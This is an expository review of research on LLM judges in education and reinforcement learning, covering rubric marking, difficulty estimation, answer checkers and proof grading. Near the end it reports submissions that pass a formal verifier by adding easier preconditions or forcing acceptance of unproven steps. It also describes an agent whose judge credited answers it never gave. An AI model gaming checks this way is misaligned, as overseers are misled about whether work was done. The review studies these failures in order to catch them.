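The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones, so guessing scores 50%. On the hard set, the 12 judges tested ranged from 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.8% for o3. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, scored 56.0% on the hard set and 84.4% on the easy set.

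The hard set contains only criteria on which capable models kept disagreeing, so 56% is not an error rate for ordinary marking. The top of the range is also uncertain, because o3 helped set the labels it was then tested on, and human annotators agreed with only 85% of a sample of labels from both sets. If the hard labels are only 85% accurate, a judge that was always right would score about 85%.

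Disagreement between models shows where errors are likely, which may be the more useful result. On 506 criteria that people had labelled, the four models were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but their majority was right only 69.5% of the time when they didn't. Kohli's results show that unanimous judges can still share an error, but a school with limited time could reasonably have teachers check the disputed criteria first.

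A judge's errors on individual criteria can also be mostly in one direction. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges agreed with human experts on 89–98% of the criteria the experts marked as unmet, but on only 22–49% of those they marked as met. A student marked by such a judge would lose a lot of credit they had earned.

### Credit for work the agent never did

Judges make the opposite error when they assess AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web search and file editing. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 42 models on 233 tasks. An LLM judge scored 4,096 of the runs, either alone or with automatic checks. The judge was given the task, a summary of the agent's actions, the agent's final files and a rubric.

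The team then audited the positive scores. Simple rules flagged 182 runs with weak evidence of any work, and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the full record of each. It found 143 scores unsupported, or 3.5% of all the judged runs:

| What had happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated the same steps until it ran out of space, leaving the task unfinished | 86 |
| The judge took the answer key in its rubric for the agent's answer | 26 |
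| The agent wrote text that looked like a tool command but never ran it | 20 |
| The output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
| The agent ran out of time | 4 |

In one case, an agent was asked to find suspicious values in a table of places. It replied that it had found none. The rubric listed two, and the judge wrote that the agent had correctly identified both.

Models running on a single local machine with limited memory for text produced 124 of the 143 cases, including all 86 loops, so the rate would differ for other agents. The rate also isn't the judge's full error rate, because the rules detected only undeserved credit with particular warning signs. The audit seems to have improved the scores. On 100 runs that experts scored independently, the average distance from the experts' scores fell from 0.098 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1.

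The judge's reasons have to be checked against the student's work. In the anomaly case, the reasons supported full credit but were false, so comparing them with the score would not have caught the error. One way to check them is to make the judge quote the passage that earns each mark and have code confirm that the passage is in the student's answer and not just in the key. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) combines cited evidence with a fixed marking procedure and adjusts scores to the human scale. Agreement with human scores improved in most of its settings.

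Judges' scores sometimes don't match their reasons. In two of the cases *RealMath-Eval* describes, the judge named the student's key error and still gave too many marks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured this by having another model decide whether a judge's critique supported its verdict. True/false verdicts matched their critiques better than 0–10 ratings did in seven of eight settings. So did verdicts written before the critique, compared with those written after it.

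A close match between the reasons and the verdict doesn't show that the reasons led to the verdict, because a judge that has already written "true" can simply produce reasons for "true". Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings, but the judges were small models, and a weak judge's mistaken critique may mislead it if it comes first. In *RubricEval*, reasoning before the verdict raised accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points over giving no reasons. Anyone setting up a judge should probably try both orders on marked examples.

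### Splitting a criterion into yes/no checks

The common advice is to break judging into small steps. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Portuguese chats, argues that a pass or fail decision on one criterion is simpler than an overall score, which forces the judge to weigh many things at once.

Take a four-mark economics question that asks for one positive and one negative impact of transnational corporations on developing countries. A mark scheme might have a single compound criterion: "Explains one positive and one negative impact, showing cause and effect." It can become four checks:

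- p: Does the answer name a positive impact?
- q: Does it explain how the corporations cause that impact?
- n: Does it name a negative impact?
- m: Does it explain how the corporations cause that impact?

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, code computes

total = p(1 + q) + n(1 + m)

A student writes that the corporations build factories, which creates jobs, and that they also avoid tax. The verdicts are yes, yes, yes and no, so the total is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. The multiplication stops a student from earning a mark for explaining an impact that isn't there. When criteria carry different weights, Zhang and colleagues use

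score = Σ w_k z_k / Σ max(w_k, 0)

where z_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and w_k is its weight, which is negative for a fault. If the weights are 2, 1, 1 and −1, an answer that meets the first two criteria and has the fault scores (2 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5.

Using code to calculate the mark from the judge's verdicts removes aggregation errors, as long as the code reads the verdicts correctly and the formula matches the mark scheme. It doesn't correct wrong verdicts on individual checks. If there are four checks, each right 90% of the time with independent errors, all four will be right on only about 66% of answers.

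Some evidence suggests that judges apply criteria more accurately one at a time. When GPT-4.1 judged one *RubricEval* criterion per call, its balanced accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 70.4% when it judged the whole checklist at once. But Pan and colleagues kept only criteria on which whole-checklist marking produced disagreement, then labelled them using models that examined each criterion individually. Both choices favour separate calls, so the real advantage is probably smaller. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement with human verdicts was about 20 points higher for yes/no verdicts than for three-level ones, partly because there are fewer verdicts to confuse.

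Other results are less encouraging. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a model split rubrics into small criteria and clarify the clauses that a panel of five judges disagreed on. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that splitting an essay rubric helped slightly on the question with the most complex rubric. The best split version had a rank correlation with human marks of 0.464, against 0.437 for the whole rubric. Splitting didn't reliably help on the other questions. One likely reason is that the total was the share of "yes" verdicts, so a trivial requirement counted as much as a central one.

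What the judge splits also matters. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Xinran Zhang (2026) had judges decide whether an answer was fully supported, partly supported or unsupported by a reference answer. In the ASQA data set, the partly supported answers left out half of the reference's content.

| Accuracy on ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
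|---|---|---|---|
| Judge splits the candidate's answer into claims | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric without splitting | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Judge splits the reference into claims | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

A judge that goes through the candidate's claims can confirm all of them without noticing what is missing. Going through the reference exposes the gaps but uses 28–29% more tokens than not splitting. On questions where the wrong answers were common misconceptions, splitting the candidate's answer worked at least as well as the unsplit rubric. The ASQA result is partly due to how Zhang built the test, because a check of the reference detects the removal of half the reference. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard of completeness, splitting the candidate's answer did better than the unsplit rubric.

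Code should always do the arithmetic, since this has no drawback. Splitting a criterion into yes/no checks is worth trying when a mark scheme already awards separate marks for separate things, but a compound criterion may depend on how well its parts fit together, and the separate checks can miss that.

### When a single prompt matched the tutor better

*LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a multi-stage judge for students preparing for the Higher School Certificate, the school-leaving exam in New South Wales. For each question, the system finds the relevant parts of the syllabus and looks up the official meaning of instruction words such as "explain". It then writes marking criteria, aligns them with official descriptions of performance, checks them against 13 official marking principles, and marks the answer criterion by criterion.

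The team compared it with a direct prompt to GPT-5 on 37 questions that one tutor had marked. The direct prompt agreed with the tutor more closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.64 and a concordance correlation of 0.81. Concordance correlation reaches 1 only if every pair of marks is identical.

This is evidence against assuming that more stages give better marks, but the comparison favoured the direct prompt, which included five questions with the tutor's marks, so GPT-5 could imitate that tutor's marking. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the tutor worked under time pressure and made some errors.

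Two disagreements show why matching the tutor was a poor test of correctness:

- **The question about transnational corporations.** One student's answer was so badly misspelt that the tutor called it incomprehensible and gave it 0. The pipeline made out points about tax avoidance and environmental damage and gave it 1 out of 4. If the question tests economics and not spelling, the pipeline's mark is easier to defend.
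- **A question asking students to discuss a worsening current account deficit.** The tutor gave 4 out of 4 and the pipeline gave 1, because the answer covered only harmful consequences. The official glossary allows points for "and/or" against, but the developers had set the pipeline to require both. Here the pipeline was wrong, and one faulty rule cost the student three marks.

Xu and colleagues therefore also compared the written justifications. Two LLM judges preferred the pipeline's justifications to GPT-5's on 19 questions, preferred GPT-5's on one, and called 17 a tie. The pipeline's wording also overlapped more with the official documents, as expected of a system built around them. Neither result shows that its marks were right, because the pipeline could quote the glossary's definition of "discuss" and still apply it wrongly. But the pipeline did record the rule it used, so the developers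 can correct the rule and re-mark every answer it affected.

A fairer test would have several qualified markers apply the official guidelines independently, settle their disagreements, and then compare both systems with the agreed marks, criterion by criterion. Sometimes the markers can't settle a disagreement because the rubric allows two readings. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai law candidate who reached the right answers and explained a good-faith exception but didn't cite its section number. One examiner treated the omission as decisive and gave a mark of 1, while two others read the rules more generously. The three LLM judges took a middle position and lowered the answer by one tier. The exam regulations don't specify which reading is correct, so the examiners would have to decide that before anyone could call the judges'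 marks right or wrong.

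## Labelling how difficult a problem is

A question's difficulty depends on who attempts it, so an LLM judge that labels questions easy or hard lacks the most important information, which is how well those people do. The judge can find clues in the wording, such as the number of steps, but a label based only on the wording is a guess about how well a particular group will do.

A strong model's own results on a question are little help in judging how difficult it is. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 99 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise coding problems. LeetCode rates a third of these problems Hard, yet 12 of the models passed more than 90% of their attempts. The Rasch model shows why such results reveal so little about difficulty. A solver with ability 1 has a 73% chance of solving a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of solving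 one of difficulty 2. For a solver with ability 6, the chances are 99.8% and 98.2%, so it would take hundreds of attempts at each question to tell which is harder.

### GPT-4o on 1,825 LeetCode problems

Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, tested whether GPT-4o could reproduce LeetCode's difficulty labels (Easy, Medium or Hard) for 1,825 problems. They prompted it to choose the label that best matched the typical experience of an upper-intermediate competitive programmer. GPT-4o labelled each problem once, without step-by-step reasoning. It received only each problem's description, from which they had removed or reworded numeric information such as limits on input size.

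The competing method was LightGBM, a gradient boosting method that builds a classifier from many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It learned from problems with LeetCode's difficulty labels. Its inputs were word frequencies from the problem description, the maximum input size, the acceptance rate and, where documented, the expected running time and memory.

| | GPT-4o | Tree model |
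|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.75% | 86.0% |
| Recall, averaged over the three labels | 31.5% | 82.4% |
| Precision, averaged over the three labels | 40.9% | 85.2% |

(Recall is the share of problems with a given true label that the method finds. Precision is the share of its uses of a label that are right.)

GPT-4o did worse than a judge that gives every problem the same label without reading it. Such a judge would have an average recall of 33.3%. If it always chose the more common of Easy and Medium, its accuracy would be at least 39.5%, because LeetCode rated 385 of the 1,825 problems Hard and at least 720 of the remaining 1,440 must have that label.

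Of the 385 Hard problems, GPT-4o labelled 321 Easy, 43 Medium and 21 Hard. Any wrong label for a Hard problem is too low, but most of these were too low by two levels. Tabib and Deedar's figures show that Hard problems account for 364 of GPT-4o's about 1,136 errors, which contradicts their statement that most of its mistakes involved Hard problems. GPT-4o also mislabelled more than half of the Easy and Medium problems.

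In a second experiment, Tabib and Deedar asked GPT-4o to write new Hard problems based on 21 real ones, with the same core algorithm, large inputs and tight limits. They removed any remarks about difficulty from the resulting 385 problems and asked GPT-4o to label them. It labelled 384 Medium and one Hard. Since it had labelled most real Hard problems Easy, they conclude that its boundaries between the labels are unstable.

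### How the feature analysis works

To find out what the tree model relied on, Tabib and Deedar calculated SHAP values, which split a prediction into a contribution from each feature:

score = average score + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The score here measures how strongly the model favours the label Hard, and φ is one feature's contribution to that score. A feature's effect can depend on which other features the model already has, so φ averages that effect over every order in which the features could be added.

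Suppose a model has two features and an average score of −1. For one problem, the input size alone would raise the score to 0, the acceptance rate alone to 0.5, and both together to 2. Input size adds 1 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, so its φ is the average, 1.25. The acceptance rate adds 1.5 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its φ is 1.75. The two contributions sum to 3, the full rise from −1 to 2. Averaging the absolute value of φ over many problems ranks the features by importance.

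Maximum input size and acceptance rate were among the most important features for Hard problems. Large inputs and low acceptance rates pushed the score towards Hard, while technical terms such as "segment tree" had less effect.

### Which conclusions hold up

Tabib and Deedar removed the numeric cues from GPT-4o's input, so their experiment can't support their claim that GPT-4o often overlooks such cues. The SHAP values can't support it either, because they describe only the tree model.

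The acceptance rate makes the comparison even more lopsided. Kaggle's *Leetcode Problem Dataset* defines it as how often a submitted answer is correct, so it records how solvers did. The record is imperfect because it counts submissions, not people, and stronger programmers may choose harder problems. But a model that receives it already has part of the answer. A newly written problem has no acceptance rate, so the 86% doesn't show how well the tree model would label one.

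The tree model had also learned LeetCode's labelling conventions from examples, which GPT-4o was not given. And the prompt referred to a fairly strong programmer, who may find many of LeetCode's Hard problems manageable. A fairer comparison would train the tree model on the descriptions alone, then give both methods the input limits and the same labelled examples.

A more basic gap in the experiment with self-written problems is that nobody measured whether the problems were hard. GPT-4o was asked for hard problems but may not have written them, in which case "Medium" could be the correct label. *AutoCode* (2025), a study of model-written programming problems, found that their difficulty depended on the seed problem, and that very hard seeds left the model little room for effective changes. If the team prepared these problems in the same way as the real ones, it also removed the large input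 limits that were supposed to make them hard.

The result that holds up is that GPT-4o, given only the wording of the problems, was worse at reproducing LeetCode's difficulty categories than giving every problem the same label. That is a good reason not to use labels from this set-up. It doesn't show how a current model would do with the full problem, or whether LeetCode's labels match what programmers find hard.

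### Estimates compared with real students

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a better standard for difficulty, the results of real students. They tested 21 models on 4,183 questions from a US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the verbal and maths sections of the SAT, a US college admission test. Each model received a question with the correct answer and estimated how difficult the question was.

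The rank correlation between the estimates and the student results is 1 if both put the questions in the same order of difficulty and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The average was highest on SAT maths (0.41) and lowest on the medical exam (0.13). The estimates also fell within a narrow range, skewed towards easy.

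The medical exam shows most clearly that questions students find hard can be easy for models. Of the third of questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were each answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. Telling a model to act as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The models' difficulty estimates were also poor predictors of their own mistakes. A model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

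Averaging each model's estimates over several student roles helped, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this to averaging out noise, since the models weren't really behaving like the students described. Combining different models raised the best correlation on SAT maths from 0.56 to 0.66, but using more than 14 models lowered it again.

Models may contain more information about how difficult humans find a problem than the difficulty labels they give. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) estimated this difficulty from models' internal states, with a correlation of about 0.88 on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. But the method has to be trained on problems whose difficulty for humans is already known.

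### The right order and the right level

A model can rank questions correctly by difficulty but rate them all too easy, or get the average difficulty about right without identifying which questions are harder. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) measured both the ranking and the average rating on 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam. The study converted the questions' official difficulty values, which come from student responses, to a scale from 1 to 10 and tested ten models with up to eight prompts each.

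| | Typical error, in points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average difficulty | 1.19 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3 | 1.40 | 0.10 |
| Phi-4 | 1.47 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.97 | 0.37 |
| o3 | 2.25 | 0.31 |

(Root-mean-square error, with the best prompt for each model.)

No model had a smaller error than a constant guess, though the constant guess can't rank anything. All ten models rated the questions too easy on average, and o3 did so by about 3 points. Brant and colleagues corrected this by adding a constant to each model's estimates, which they learned from questions with known difficulty. To see what this can repair, split the error in two:

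mean squared error = (average error)² + (spread of the errors)²

For o3, the correction cut the typical error from 3.53 points to 1.80. Most of the original squared error came from an average offset of about 3.04 points in o3's ratings (3.53² ≈ 3.04² + 1.80²). The correction didn't change the order of the ratings, so the rank correlation stayed at 0.21.

Stretching or shrinking the estimates as well would reduce the error further. With the best straight-line correction, the remaining error is the spread of the true difficulties multiplied by √(1 − r²). If r is 0.37, the highest correlation in the table, the error is 1.19 × 0.93, or about 1.11 points, which is only about 7% less than the constant guess's error.

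These models received the questions in English translation, with written descriptions in place of diagrams, and errors were usually larger on questions with visual material. A model that can inspect the original page might do better.

Brant and colleagues also added "students in [country]" to the prompt. This changed the estimates slightly, by about 0.35 points across seven countries, and the changes didn't consistently match real differences in performance. Naming a population in the prompt may therefore not be enough for a model to predict how that population would perform.

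### Simulated examinees

Researchers can estimate how difficult questions are by counting the mistakes models make when answering them, instead of asking for a difficulty rating. This works badly if the models make very few mistakes. So in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) told the model exactly what each simulated student could and couldn't do.

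Their test had 15 fraction-subtraction questions, which 536 middle-school students had answered. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the subject into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number.
2. Form all 32 combinations of skills that a student might or might not have.
3. Describe one combination in plain sentences and have the model answer all 15 questions as that student.
4. Repeat for 536 simulated students and fit the Rasch model to their answers.

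Without student profiles, Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode produced difficulty estimates that had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the human ones and a typical error of 6.31 on the Rasch scale. With evenly distributed profiles, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 1.30. When the mix of profiles matched the real students, the correlation and the error were both 0.90.

This is much better than the role-play in Li and colleagues' study, probably because "weak student" doesn't tell a model which mistakes to make. But it was the best result among eight model configurations, and it used the real students' answers to set the mix of profiles. For Qwen 3.5 27B, evenly distributed profiles lowered the rank correlation from 0.54 to 0.42. The test was also short and decades old, and experts had already listed the skills it tested. Listing the skills would be harder for an essay question.

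*Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (Liu, Murch and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 17 open models with the exam results of more than 220 university physics students. The questions came in banks of variants that were supposed to be equally hard. The correlation between model and student success on the variants in a bank ranged from −0.37 to 0.54, depending on the bank. Only 5 to 20 students answered each variant, so some of the disagreement is noise in the student results.

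Among the 13 banks with both kinds of data, the models flagged two of the three that were uneven for students and wrongly flagged two others. The models' wrong answers were sometimes more useful than their success rates. In a question about a stunt performer falling 15 m onto a mat, their wrong answers pointed to the question's failure to specify whether the height was measured from the ground or from the compressed mat, which students had also asked about during the exam. Simulated test-takers are therefore useful for finding questions that someone should check, but not for setting a question's final difficulty.

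### Wrong labels in adaptive practice

Adaptive practice software chooses a pupil's next question by comparing an estimate of their ability with the difficulty labels. If it aims for a 73% chance of success, it picks a question labelled one unit below the pupil's ability, so a pupil with ability 0 gets a question labelled −1. If the question's real difficulty is 0.5, the pupil's chance of success is only 38%. When the pupil gets it wrong, the software also lowers its estimate of their ability, because the question is labelled as easy.

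If every label is too low by the same 1.5 units, the error partly cancels out. After enough answers, the software's estimate of the pupil's ability is also 1.5 units too low, so the gap between ability and difficulty is right again. But the first few questions will have been too hard, and the reported ability can't be compared with a result from a properly calibrated test. Errors in ranking the questions by difficulty don't cancel out, so pupils keep getting work that is harder or easier than intended.

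The repair is to estimate difficulty from pupils' answers. If n pupils of known ability each have a chance p of success, the uncertainty in a question's Rasch difficulty is roughly

1 / √(n p(1 − p))

When p is 0.5, this error is 0.2 units for 100 pupils and 0.45 for 20. If the questions' difficulties have a spread of one unit, a model estimate with a correlation of 0.4 has an error of about 0.92, even after ideal calibration. By this rough arithmetic, the model estimate is no more accurate than one based on five pupils' answers.

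A model's estimate of a question's difficulty can still be useful before anyone has answered the question. A platform could use these estimates to decide which new questions to try out first, then replace the estimates as answers arrive. Any correction for level needs rechecking when the pupils or the scale change.

### Choosing training problems for a policy

In reinforcement learning, a difficulty label needs to reflect how hard a problem is for the policy, so a label that is accurate for humans can be badly wrong. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) defines a problem's difficulty as 1 − p, where p is the policy's current chance of solving it. Developers can estimate p by sampling several answers from the policy and taking the fraction that pass.

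This is also the quantity that determines whether a problem can teach the policy anything in group-based training, where a group of answers that all pass or all fail produces no advantage. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, give the chance that a group of G answers contains both:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 answers includes both correct and incorrect ones is almost 100% when p is 0.5, 56% when p is 0.05, and only 15% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Suppose a judge labels a problem Hard because most people fail it, but the policy solves it 99% of the time. About 85% of the groups sampled for that problem will then contain only correct answers and contribute nothing to training.

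Selecting problems by measured success seems to help. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training on easy and medium problems gave better results than training on the full set, which included the hardest. Li, Chen and Lu compared different ranges of difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and re-measured each problem's difficulty as the policy changed. Staying with medium problems gave a test accuracy of 64.5%. Moving on to moderately harder ones gave 65.9%, and going harder still gave 64.1%. These are averages of only three training runs, and the differences are small.

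A difficulty label can go out of date during training because the policy improves. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which covers a small language model, describes filtering the problems again with the current policy between major stages to remove those that had become too easy. *RLVE* (2025) adjusts difficulty automatically by generating problems at numbered levels and adding a harder level once the policy's success rate at the current top level passes a threshold.

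Measuring a success rate reliably takes more samples than developers often collect. Chakma and colleagues labelled a problem difficult if a small Qwen model solved it at most 10% of the time. They then estimated the overlap between two independent sets of such labels, defined as the number of problems labelled difficult in both sets divided by the number labelled difficult in either. With 8 to 16 answers per problem, the overlap was only 0.63 to 0.73, and reaching 0.80 took about 40 answers. Most of the disagreement came from problems close to the threshold. Failure in a few attempts is also weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem. Of 218 problems excluded because the model had earned no reward on them in training, it solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts.

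These unstable labels didn't clearly harm training. Two versions of the difficulty filter removed 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal, but the resulting models differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of that size. Developers can probably tolerate some noise when they use success rates to choose a mix of problems, but they should collect many more answers before discarding a particular problem as unsolvable.

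Researchers should also check some of the rejected answers by hand. If the verifier rejects correct answers because of their format, a problem that the policy can solve will look impossible, and a difficulty filter will remove it.

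## Deciding whether an answer is correct: false acceptances and false rejections

Many questions have a single correct answer, so a checker only has to decide whether a response matches the reference. It can still get this wrong, because people and models write the same answer in many ways.

### Comparing "0.5" with "1/2"

A rule-based checker is ordinary code that usually works in three steps:

1. Extract the final answer, for example from a box at the end of the solution.
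2. Normalise it by removing details that don't affect its meaning, such as extra spaces.
3. Compare it with the reference as a string of characters, a number or an algebraic expression.

If the code compares only characters, it rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". It accepts the answer if it first converts both to numbers, so the verdict depends on which conversions the programmer thought to include.

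An LLM judge can also handle conversions that nobody wrote a rule for. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the reference was π/4 and the answer was 45°. A rule-based checker rejected the answer, while a small language model converted the degrees to radians and accepted it. But the model's conversions aren't guaranteed to be right.

### Two error rates

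The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts. The false rejection rate, r, is the share of correct answers that it rejects:

a = P(accept | answer wrong)

r = P(reject | answer correct)

These are conditional rates, because one covers only wrong answers and the other only correct ones. Accuracy mixes them in proportions that depend on c, the share of answers that are correct:

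accuracy = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)(1 − a)

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the two rates separately for this reason. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports the rates that Cai's team found on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. The last two columns of the table below apply the formula to those rates.

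| | False rejections | False acceptances | Accuracy if 90% of answers are correct | Accuracy if 10% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 10.4% | 0% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| LLM verifier | 16.2% | 33.6% | 82.1% | 68.1% |
| Program that rejects everything | 100% | 0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |

When only one answer in ten is correct, the LLM verifier is less accurate than a program that rejects every answer. Out of 1,000 answers, it passes about 84 correct ones and 302 wrong ones, so almost four in five of the answers it passes are wrong. These results come from one verifier on one set of problems, and a stronger model could do much better.

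Some published figures look like these rates but have a different denominator. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule checker had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. That figure is a share of the rejected answers, whereas the false rejection rate is a share of the correct answers. The rule checker in the table rejects only 10.4% of correct answers, but it would also produce the 38.5% figure on a set where about 86% of the answers were correct.

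### How often rules reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues tested three common rule-based checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to problems from four maths data sets. They used GPT-4o's labels as the correct verdicts, after confirming that these agreed closely with human labels (a kappa of 0.93). About 99% or more of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted only 78% to 95% of the correct answers, depending on the checker and data set. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger solvers, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the complicated problems that only those solvers can get right.

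The 99% figure is the rules' precision, and it doesn't show that their false acceptance rate is low. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a checker accepts 860 of those and 9 of the 100 wrong ones. Its precision is 99%, but its false acceptance rate is 9%.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested rule checkers without human labels. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction differently, so any rejection of a rewrite must be an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites within their stated scope. Two configurations of Math-Verify, a widely used library, rejected "1/2" when it ended in a full stop. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in one of those configurations, so most of its errors should be easy to fix.

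The two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Part of this disagreement comes from notation that the narrower configuration isn't meant to handle, such as sets and unreduced fractions, but a developer who picks the wrong configuration will still reject correct answers. None of these percentages is a false rejection rate for real work, because pupils and models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often.

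### Rules that accept and judges that reject

It is tempting to conclude that rules make false rejections and judges make false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi argue that the direction of the errors depends instead on what the checker tests and who built it, and there are plenty of counterexamples to the simpler view:

- **A rule with a loose tolerance.** One of the checkers in Xin's audit allows a relative error of one part in 10,000. It therefore accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none below that.
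- **Tests that miss bugs.** The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, accept 15.3% of a base model's programs that a larger set of tests rejects. On inspection, only about half of these apparent false acceptances were real.
- **A strict model.** AceMath-7B-RM, which scores maths solutions, accepted just 2.0% of wrong answers in one study but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

One checker can make both errors. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit of 200 cases in which code accepted two circuit outputs that were wrong by one unit, because the error was within its tolerance. The code also rejected six correct 3D surfaces because they used a different mesh from the reference. Widening the tolerance would accept more wrong outputs like the two from the circuits, and narrowing it would reject more results that differ only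 by rounding.

### Checking without a reference answer

A judge without a reference answer has to find the error in a solution, or solve the problem itself and compare. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Variation in Verification*, using each of 15 models as both solver and verifier. The verifier received a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned step by step, then returned a verdict.

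When used as a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, and 83% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the difference isn't simply due to the stronger model failing on different problems.

The likely reason is that stronger solvers make more convincing mistakes. Weak solvers often contradict themselves or make obvious errors. A strong solver may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from that mistake, so each later step follows from the one before. A separate analysis found fewer surface-level errors in the work of stronger solvers, which supports this explanation.

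This makes filtering least useful for the best solvers. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct solution. If the weak solver is right 50% of the time, discarding the rejected solutions raises the share of correct ones to 76%. If the strong solver is right 90% of the time, filtering raises the share only to about 92%.

Problem difficulty mainly affected false rejections. Verifiers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the solution, so a verifier that couldn't solve the problem would reject a correct solution that disagreed with its wrong answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections contained such a mistake. More capable verifiers did steadily better on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard maths problems balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. A trustworthy reference answer is probably a better remedy where one exists.

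### Grading full proofs

A reference helps less with a proof, because a problem may have many valid proofs and a single bad step can invalidate one that looks right. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, such as an unjustified use of a lemma. Each error was meant to cost particular marks. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7, and their agreement with each other had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert grades as closely.

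Planted errors show which mistakes a judge misses, but they may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The result is also hard to generalise because there were few problems. Ospanov and colleagues improved the grading by having a model argue for each of the eight possible grades and then repeatedly score those arguments. Their method made more attempts at grades that looked promising or had received few attempts. This raised kappa by 26.4% over an earlier proof grader.

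In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, an LLM judge agreed with experts about as well as two of the experts agreed with each other. On a set of graduate-level proofs, GPT-5's accuracy was 82% according to the judge and 81% according to the experts. On one topic, however, the experts mostly reported that the answers contained invented claims, while the judge classified the same answers as using the wrong algorithm.

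Judges can also wrongly assume that the question is correct. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes university-level problems that ask for a proof of a false statement. In one about minimum spanning trees, judges deducted marks from strong solvers for finding a counterexample. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave 0.9 out of 1, although it wrote that the student's insight was better than the flawed question. In an algebra problem, human graders gave zero to solutions that "proved" a false statement, while the judges gave them credit. Telling the judge to check whether the statement is true before grading might help, but the judge would again have to solve the problem.

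Proof assistants such as Lean avoid much of this by checking every step of a proof written in a formal language, but their guarantee covers only the formal statement. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) identifies two ways a submission can pass without solving the original problem. It can change the problem, for example by adding a precondition that makes it easier, or it can include a command that makes the verifier accept a step without proof. The study's system compares each submission's specification with the original and blocks both.

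Translating ordinary mathematics into a formal statement can also introduce errors. In one case from *Fyan* (2026), a misplaced delimiter in a sum made the formal statement false, but an LLM judge accepted it as a faithful translation. Even a perfect proof checker can't correct a mistranslation, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the original.

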